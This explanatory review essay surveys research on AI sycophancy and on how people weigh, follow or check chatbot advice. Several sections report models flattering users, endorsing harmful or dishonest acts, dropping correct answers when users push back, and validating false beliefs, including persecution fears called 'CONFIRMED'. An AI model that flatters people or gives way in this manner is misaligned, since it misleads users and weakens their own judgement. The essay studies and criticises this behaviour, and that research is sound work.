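People also ask AI to judge how they have treated someone else. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven models that anyone can download. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

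The first set of questions were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had answered. These human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. It is unclear from the paper whether this means 48 percentage points or a relative increase of 48%, but its chart shows differences from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

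The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The third set contained statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of these. The paper reports that, across the tests, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

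The scoring affects these figures. Replies to the advice requests and harmful statements counted only if they clearly endorsed or rejected the act. For the advice requests, this left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027, so the rates don't cover the many replies that avoided a verdict. For the Reddit conflicts, the models had to give a one-word verdict and could not say that both sides had a point. The researchers had chosen these posts in a way that made the human endorsement rate zero, so every disagreement with the community counted as sycophancy. Some of these disagreements may have been ordinary errors or defensible differences of opinion.

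Strangers on Reddit may also be the wrong people to compare with an AI. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote to *Science* about the study, and the researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, concedes that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. An editor, a neutral outsider and a supportive friend would not agree with someone equally often. The researchers chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be neutral. A comparison with close friends might give a different result, since friends often take a person's side too.

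Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how common sycophancy is in everyday use. The company sampled a million conversations with its Claude chatbot from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests.

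An automated grader then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality, and these figures imply that they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations.

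The 9% is consistent with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts. They tested older models on cases where the user was supposedly wrong, while many of the people asking Claude for guidance had probably done nothing that called for criticism.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against its answer, and in 9% of those where the user didn't. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% for other topics, and Anthropic mentions this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. But if pushback has the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would raise that rate by only about half a percentage point. More of the difference may come from Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was at fault, or helped a user see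 romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic used these patterns to create practice conversations for training later models. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, also had a lower rate. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

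Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things change between models. The grader was also a Claude model, so it might miss faults it shares with the models it grades.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how being agreed with affects people, with 2,405 participants in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where other users had blamed the person who posted it, and then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The first experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

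The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply compared with a disagreeing one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
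| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

People also trusted the agreeing AI more, rating its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair", and an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the AI had agreed or disagreed with them. In the second experiment, people rated a reply as less trustworthy and lower in quality if they thought an AI had written it, but agreement changed their view of the conflict just as much as when they thought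 a person had written it.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from condemnation. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

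Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one that presented several points of view. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more or become worse at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. But they leave open whether one agreeable conversation does much harm compared with a balanced one.

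Being more willing to apologise isn't always an improvement either. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be at fault. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

Repeated conversations may have different effects. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. People who used an AI that agreed with them became more inclined to seek its advice than those who used a neutral one, and almost as inclined as they were to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on their readiness to accept that they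 might be wrong (intellectual humility).

### What happens when developers train for warmth

The experiment by Liao and Sundar showed that a friendly tone can make people believe false claims. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked whether training a model to be friendly also makes it produce more false claims. They rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models on them, including GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models.

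The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* give an increase of 10 to 30 points, which fits the worse cases better than the average.

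When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, one original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and suggested that declassified documents supported the claim that he had escaped.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had mostly kept their abilities. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

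However, the researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality. Training on validation may have taught the models to agree, and a friendly style without it might do less harm. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may be less affected. The experiment shows that warmth can make a model less accurate if developers don't guard against it, but a friendly chatbot isn't necessarily less accurate than a blunt one.

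### How approval and agreement reinforce each other

These findings suggest a loop that can continue without anyone checking whether the model's agreement is deserved. People give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. If developers train models on those ratings, the models agree more. People then trust the models more, return to them, and give more favourable ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using automated methods to find exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. When a conversation risked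 giving someone false beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude had validated what the person already thought. In some of the worst cases, people who believed others were persecuting them asked "am I crazy?" and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users chose to rate thumbs up or thumbs down. Exchanges with moderate or severe risks got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's words against their own values, and they often regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything was wrong. The study compared different conversations, so it doesn't show the same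 people changing their minds, but it does suggest that ratings can identify harm only when users recognise it.

The evidence for the second step, from ratings to training, is weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the one it scored highest. If it had favoured harmful replies, it would have chosen them more often as the number of options grew, but the share of harmful choices stayed about the same. This preference model did little to discourage harmful replies, but it didn't strongly encourage them, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

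Agreement increases trust only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People trusted neutral or mildly affirming replies more than critical ones, but trust fell when the flattery became excessive and the AI seemed biased and eager to please. The fall was somewhat smaller in some relationship scenarios. Cheng and colleagues compared only agreement and disapproval, so they could not have seen this pattern. The pattern suggests that training AI on users' approval would favour agreement that users don't recognise as flattery, which is harder to guard against than excessive praise.

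People may also choose an agreeable model knowingly. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

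Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will fix the problem without outside pressure, because agreement attracts users. Developers can reduce sycophancy, though. After the public complained, OpenAI withdrew changes that had made its chatbot too agreeable. Anthropic trained its models against sycophancy in relationship advice. In *The Granularity Gap*, even simple instructions reduced Gemini's sycophancy towards people with an inflated opinion of themselves by 61%.

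### The case for encouragement

An AI is sometimes right to reassure people or agree with them. Someone who blames themselves for a friend's illness needs to hear that it wasn't their fault, and someone bullied by a colleague may be right to refuse to apologise. A model that criticised everyone would get cases like these wrong and would make no fewer mistakes overall.

Encouragement can also make people more willing to show their work. Students in the Australian survey liked AI feedback partly because its tone was less negative. A harsh chatbot might give more candid feedback, but people might show it fewer first drafts. *The Future of Feedback* (2026) suggests that AI could praise effort, strategy or improvement more consistently than people often do, and help students work through criticism. It also warns that praise from a machine may mean less to them. The fall in genuineness that Zhang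 and colleagues measured gives that concern some support.

Sympathetic replies comfort people. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with an AI, those whose AI agreed with them felt more cared for and valued than those who talked to a neutral one, but did not find its information significantly more useful. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants company, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to end a marriage.

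A reply can be kind about a person's feelings without agreeing with their conclusions. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, whether the reply supported or criticised people's behaviour affected whether they thought they were right and wanted to make amends, but a friendlier tone made no significant difference. A chatbot that warmly tells someone they owe their sister an apology would therefore probably influence them about as much as one that says so coldly.

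## How far people follow AI advice

People who read a chatbot's answer have to decide how much to change their own. Much of what psychologists know about this kind of decision comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which people make an estimate, see advice from another person, and then give a final estimate.

### The usual discount on advice

People's judgments would usually be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice.

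Researchers usually compare this figure with 50%. If two people are equally good at guessing and their errors are independent, averaging their guesses partly cancels out the errors. Under these assumptions, moving 50% of the way toward the advice cuts the expected squared error by half, and moving 39% of the way cuts it by 48%. So if everyone moves 39%, they lose little accuracy by discounting the advice. But if 39% of people adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it, the advice wouldn't improve accuracy, because every final estimate would still be one person's unaided guess.

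Discounting advice does more harm when the adviser is better than the person. If the adviser's typical error is half as large, the best weight to give the advice is 80%, which cuts the expected squared error by 80%. A weight of 39% cuts it by only 59%, leaving about twice as much error. In the data that Bailey and colleagues combined, people did take some account of quality. They moved 48% of the way towards advisers who seemed good, 37% towards advisers they knew nothing about, and 32% towards advisers who seemed poor.

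### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and used details from real applications to predict how well business school students had done. The model used the same details. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they did, some saw both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

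The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. When predicting how US states ranked for airline passengers, for example, it was off by about four places on average, while people were off by more than eight. But in all four studies that varied what people saw first, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model beat the human. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen its results, although in one of the four studies this difference could have been due to chance.

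People seemed to judge the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People who saw their own errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves, even though those errors were larger than the model's.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from people. They gave everyone the same advice but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates. When 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% towards the same advice from people. The figures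 were 37% and 21% for predicting songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
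|---|---|---|
| What people knew of the algorithm's record | Some had seen its forecasts miss | Nothing |
| The human alternative | Usually their own forecasts | Usually other people's estimates |
| What they did | Chose one source for their bonus | Usually adjusted their own estimate |
| Result | Less use of the algorithm after seeing it err | More weight on the algorithm's advice |

Whether people could use their own judgement instead of the algorithm explains part of the conflict. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues gave the airline task from the earlier paper to 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. Having to choose one source doesn't explain the conflict, because in another experiment Logg and colleagues let some people choose whether to get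 advice on the photograph from an algorithm or another participant, and 75% chose the algorithm.

Most of the conflict between the two papers comes from whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or had no clear preference, much as Logg and colleagues found. People who had seen its mistakes were less willing to use it, even when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole reason.

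People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from an algorithm that combined 314 estimates, and others that it came from one person picked at random. People moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 24% of the way towards the individual's. By the researchers' benchmarks, they should have moved 100% and 50%, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

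Experts discounted advice more than the public did. Logg and colleagues compared how 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public used advice on a weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals when the advice came from the algorithm.

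### When people prefer a human adviser

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain such differences across 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63).

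These differences are modest, and the groups overlap a great deal. If responses follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.27 in favour of AI means that a random person's response to AI would be more favourable than another person's response to a human about 58% of the time. With a gap of 0.50 in favour of the human, the human would get the more favourable response about 64% of the time.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) says that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances. This preference may be a mistake if the task is only to classify a photograph of a mole, but it makes more sense if the doctor will also ask about other illnesses and discuss treatment.

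People's preferences also depend on whether they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that compared people who only judged advice with people who had to decide whether to take it. Those who only judged it rated human and AI advice about equally, while those who had to decide generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones, but were more willing to adopt a plan a human had recommended. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little to do with the person's own life. This may help explain Logg and colleagues' results, since their participants had little reason to care about a stranger's weight or next week's music chart.

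Research that only asks people for their opinions may therefore make them seem more willing to take AI advice than they are. Qin and colleagues similarly found more appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. A third meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 76,142 people. They argue that resistance to AI depends on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from the way researchers study it.

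These averages compare AI with a human adviser, but people asking a chatbot late at night may have no human to ask. Someone who would prefer a doctor may still follow a chatbot's advice closely when it is the only advice they have.

### When AI is always ready with an answer

In the judge-advisor system, people normally have to give an estimate, but in daily life they can also admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions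 that this model nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people could ask the model the questions directly. The later experiments used wrong answers recorded from the model. People could ask to see these answers in Studies 1b, 2 and 3, and saw them automatically in Study 4. In Studies 2, 3 and 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

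| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
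| Study 3, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI almost never declined to answer. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it (9.2% against 27.5% across the last three experiments). People with AI were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 against 29.6 for people without it in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence.

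Paying people for accuracy partly reversed these effects. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment rule at every question, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when accuracy didn't affect their pay. They also answered correctly more often and declined to answer more often. But they still got about 76% of questions wrong with AI, compared with 32% without it, which meant losing about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it. In Study 2, payment did not significantly reduce confidence among people with AI, who reported an average of 73.5 when they stood to gain or lose money.

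Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available. They found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that AI changed people's willingness to judge for themselves rather than their ability.

Some people who declined to answer may not have been trying. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". Participants who wanted to finish quickly could copy the AI's answer if they had one, or leave the question blank if they didn't. This could explain part of the difference, especially when wrong answers carried no penalty.

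Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight, but the two are hard to compare. People in judge-advisor experiments commit to an estimate before they see the advice, and Marcoccia's participants did not. A shift of 39% toward the advice can be measured for numerical estimates, but not for answers like "red" and "blue". Because the participants gave no first answers, we also can't tell how many gave up an answer they remembered and how many never tried to remember one.

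### Cognitive surrender and confidence

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slower deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add artificial cognition outside the brain as System 3, and argue that it can either support the other two or replace them.

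They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Shaw and Nave varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated the pattern.

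The experiments are better evidence for this behaviour than for a third system of thought. Someone who copies an answer without reading it may respond in the same way as someone who has good reason to think the AI is better at puzzles than they are, but only the first has stopped thinking about whether to believe the answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people expected of the AI before they used it.

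In the first experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked. People were more likely to request the plan when they had more confidence in AI and less in themselves, which is a sensible way to decide if both judgements are accurate.

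In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned some of 300 people to receive the AI's plan. Those who received it became more confident both in the AI and in themselves. Confidence in the AI makes people more likely to ask for advice, while confidence in themselves makes them less likely to, so people who receive a plan might ask for either more or less help next time, depending on which kind of confidence grew more.

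Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since people who took the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan, and people who used the plans tended to miss it. They may have assumed that a long plan was complete, much as readers assume that an answer with a long explanation is right.

### Following personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives, which experiments on films and puzzles don't show. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a study of 2,302 UK adults, most of whom talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal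 problems said they had followed its advice.

The figure was 59.5% in the control group, which had only discussed hobbies. That makes the 75.6% less remarkable, because it suggests that many people will say they followed a suggestion after almost any friendly conversation. Participants may also have remembered the suggestions they acted on better than the ones they ignored.

People followed serious advice as well as trivial advice. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. People also followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, based on another AI model's ratings of how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. The researchers did not experimentally vary the stakes, so other differences between the conversations could have affected these rates.

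Some versions of the chatbot had access to participants' personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. People followed the advice of these versions slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%), which fits the argument by Qin and colleagues that people care whether an adviser considers their circumstances. But nearly three-quarters followed the advice even without this information, so personalisation explains only a small part of the result. Participants also could not choose a human adviser instead.

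People weren't clearly wrong to follow the advice. The researchers used a filter to catch harmful replies before anyone saw them, and their later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. But people who received personal advice had no lasting improvement in well-being compared with those who had talked about hobbies, and their well-being was temporarily lower. Even good advice from one conversation may not improve a career or relationship within three weeks. The trial also didn't compare AI advice with advice from a friend or professional, so it doesn't show whether the AI's advice was less useful than a person's.

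### Does following wrong advice mean relying too much?

Someone who follows a usually reliable adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice, but may still do better than someone who ignores the adviser. Experiments like those by Marcoccia and colleagues therefore don't necessarily show that people rely on AI too much. When researchers choose questions that the AI gets wrong, its advice is right less often, which changes how much people should rely on it.

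Suppose someone answering yes-or-no questions alone is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent of the AI's, and nothing in an answer shows whether it is right. The table shows what happens if they always follow the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy if they always follow it | How often the AI is right when the two disagree | Correct answers the person gives up per 100 questions |
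|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 93% | 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 67% | 15 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 57 |

The person accepts every piece of wrong advice in all four rows, so a researcher who measured only this would record complete overreliance each time. But always following the advice is the best policy in the first two rows and a bad one in the other two. Schemmer and colleagues, Fregosi and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all ran experiments with advice that was right half the time, as in the third row. The film questions are closer to the fourth row.

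Participants in the film experiments didn't know which model had produced the advice, and they had probably used better ones. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. The researchers acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and that nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that is usually right.

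The payment rule made answering profitable on average whenever a person had more than a 50% chance of being right. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that is roughly the chance they gave themselves of being right, they had good reason to answer, and their mistake was to believe that the AI's answer was probably right. People without AI reported an average confidence of 37.7 but declined only 21% of questions, so they may also have answered too often.

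The base-rate objection doesn't fully justify how people followed the AI. Participants with AI gave more correct answers when accuracy affected their pay, even though pay doesn't change whether a person's memory or the AI is more likely to be right. This suggests that some had been copying the AI's answers when a little thought would have served them better. Saving effort on an unpaid film quiz is a minor fault, but the same habit could be harmful when people ask about something important.

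People may also have evidence that a particular answer is wrong. Someone who clearly remembers the film should trust their memory over a model they expect to be right 75% of the time. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone can test an answer of 10 cents by adding up the prices, which come to $1.20. The AI's usual accuracy is a weaker justification for accepting a wrong answer that people could easily have tested, so the experiments by Shaw and Nave are potentially stronger evidence of overreliance than the film experiments.

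A fairer test would give each group of people an AI with a different accuracy, tell them how accurate it is on the type of question they face, and record how often they follow its right and wrong answers. If people followed a 95% accurate AI much more often than a 50% accurate one, they would be responding sensibly, even if they accepted many of its errors. Recording both would also show how much good advice people reject. In the Oxford medical trial, participants often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, and a warning to rely on AI less might have made this worse.

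Even when following an AI is better than guessing, it may not be the best choice. Someone with a headache may do better by following a chatbot's advice than by relying on their own knowledge of drugs, and better still by calling a pharmacist.

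## When people check an answer

People can check an answer by calling a pharmacist, opening a link, running a program or redoing a sum. They can also ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Checking takes time or effort, so people have to choose which answers to check.

### A rule for when to check

A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check would reveal the error × loss if the answer is wrong > cost of checking

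Suppose two friends disagree about the year a film came out and ask a chatbot. They think there is a 10% chance its answer is wrong, and a film database would reveal a wrong answer 95% of the time. If believing the wrong year would bother them about as much as losing 50 pence, checking the database is worth 0.10 × 0.95 × 50 = 4.75 pence. If the check takes a minute and they value that minute at 15 pence, it isn't worth making.

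Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the painkiller. A pharmacist would catch the mistake 95% of the time, and a bad reaction would be as unwelcome as losing £2,000. Calling the pharmacist is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × £2,000 = £95, and takes perhaps £3 worth of time. This answer is half as likely to be wrong as the one about the film, but it is much more important to check. Calling would remain worthwhile until the chance of a mistake fell below about one in 630, so there could still be good reason to call even if the chatbot were much more accurate.

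The rule leaves out timing and the harm a check can do. A check prevents a loss only if it comes in time, so the person should call the pharmacist before taking the tablet. A check can also make someone give up a correct answer, and the expected harm from that should count against checking. This harm is small with a competent pharmacist, but it can be large when people ask a chatbot to reconsider.

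The chance of an error is usually the hardest to estimate. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. People probably have a better idea of the consequences of a mistake, so the stakes are often a better guide to what to check than how doubtful an answer seems.

### Testing the rule with mazes

The idea that people weigh mental effort against its rewards comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and tested it in five experiments with 731 people. They argued that people overrely on AI partly by choice, when checking seems like too much work for too little benefit. The rule above simplifies their account.

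Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

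| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Made the maze larger, with no route shown | Higher in medium mazes than in small ones |
| Highlighted the route on the maze | Lower in large mazes, no clear change in small or medium ones |
| Described the route in words instead of highlighting it | Higher in medium and large mazes |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall | Zero among the 15 people who saw this |
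| Paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Lower |

These results mostly fit the account, since people caught more errors when checking was easier or paid better. The account may also explain why explanations didn't help in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Reading an explanation of a law-school admission question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would also help in medium mazes, but it did not clearly help people catch errors there. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, but almost any failed prediction could be explained that way unless researchers measure effort separately. In their last experiment, they tried to do this by letting 76 people give up part of their reward for an easier task. People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium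 maze than in a small one. Given the earlier result, they may have valued highlighting mainly for saving effort.

A maze is also unusually easy to check, because the route contains all the evidence anyone needs, while a chatbot's explanation of why two drugs are safe together does not. Participants could lose at most 50 cents on a maze, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when the stakes are high.

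### What people type after an answer

Biswas and Lin looked for signs of checking in real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. The dataset contained 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 pairs, the answer made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and the user's message engaged with it. An AI model sorted the user messages from those 368,644 pairs into three categories.

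Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an agency's notice, applications close on Friday. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking the answer, which means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer. A user who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging it. A user who moves on to ask how to fill in the form is accepting the answer, even if they privately doubt it.

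Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges, or about 22% of all the pairs. This behaviour was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70% of those exchanges. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. This may be partly because technical help is easier to check than writing, since a computer often shows when a fix has failed.

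The wording of an answer poorly predicted how users replied. Users checked and challenged answers that expressed uncertainty slightly more often. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted replies better (0.59) than the features of the answer did (0.55), but both scores were low on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1.

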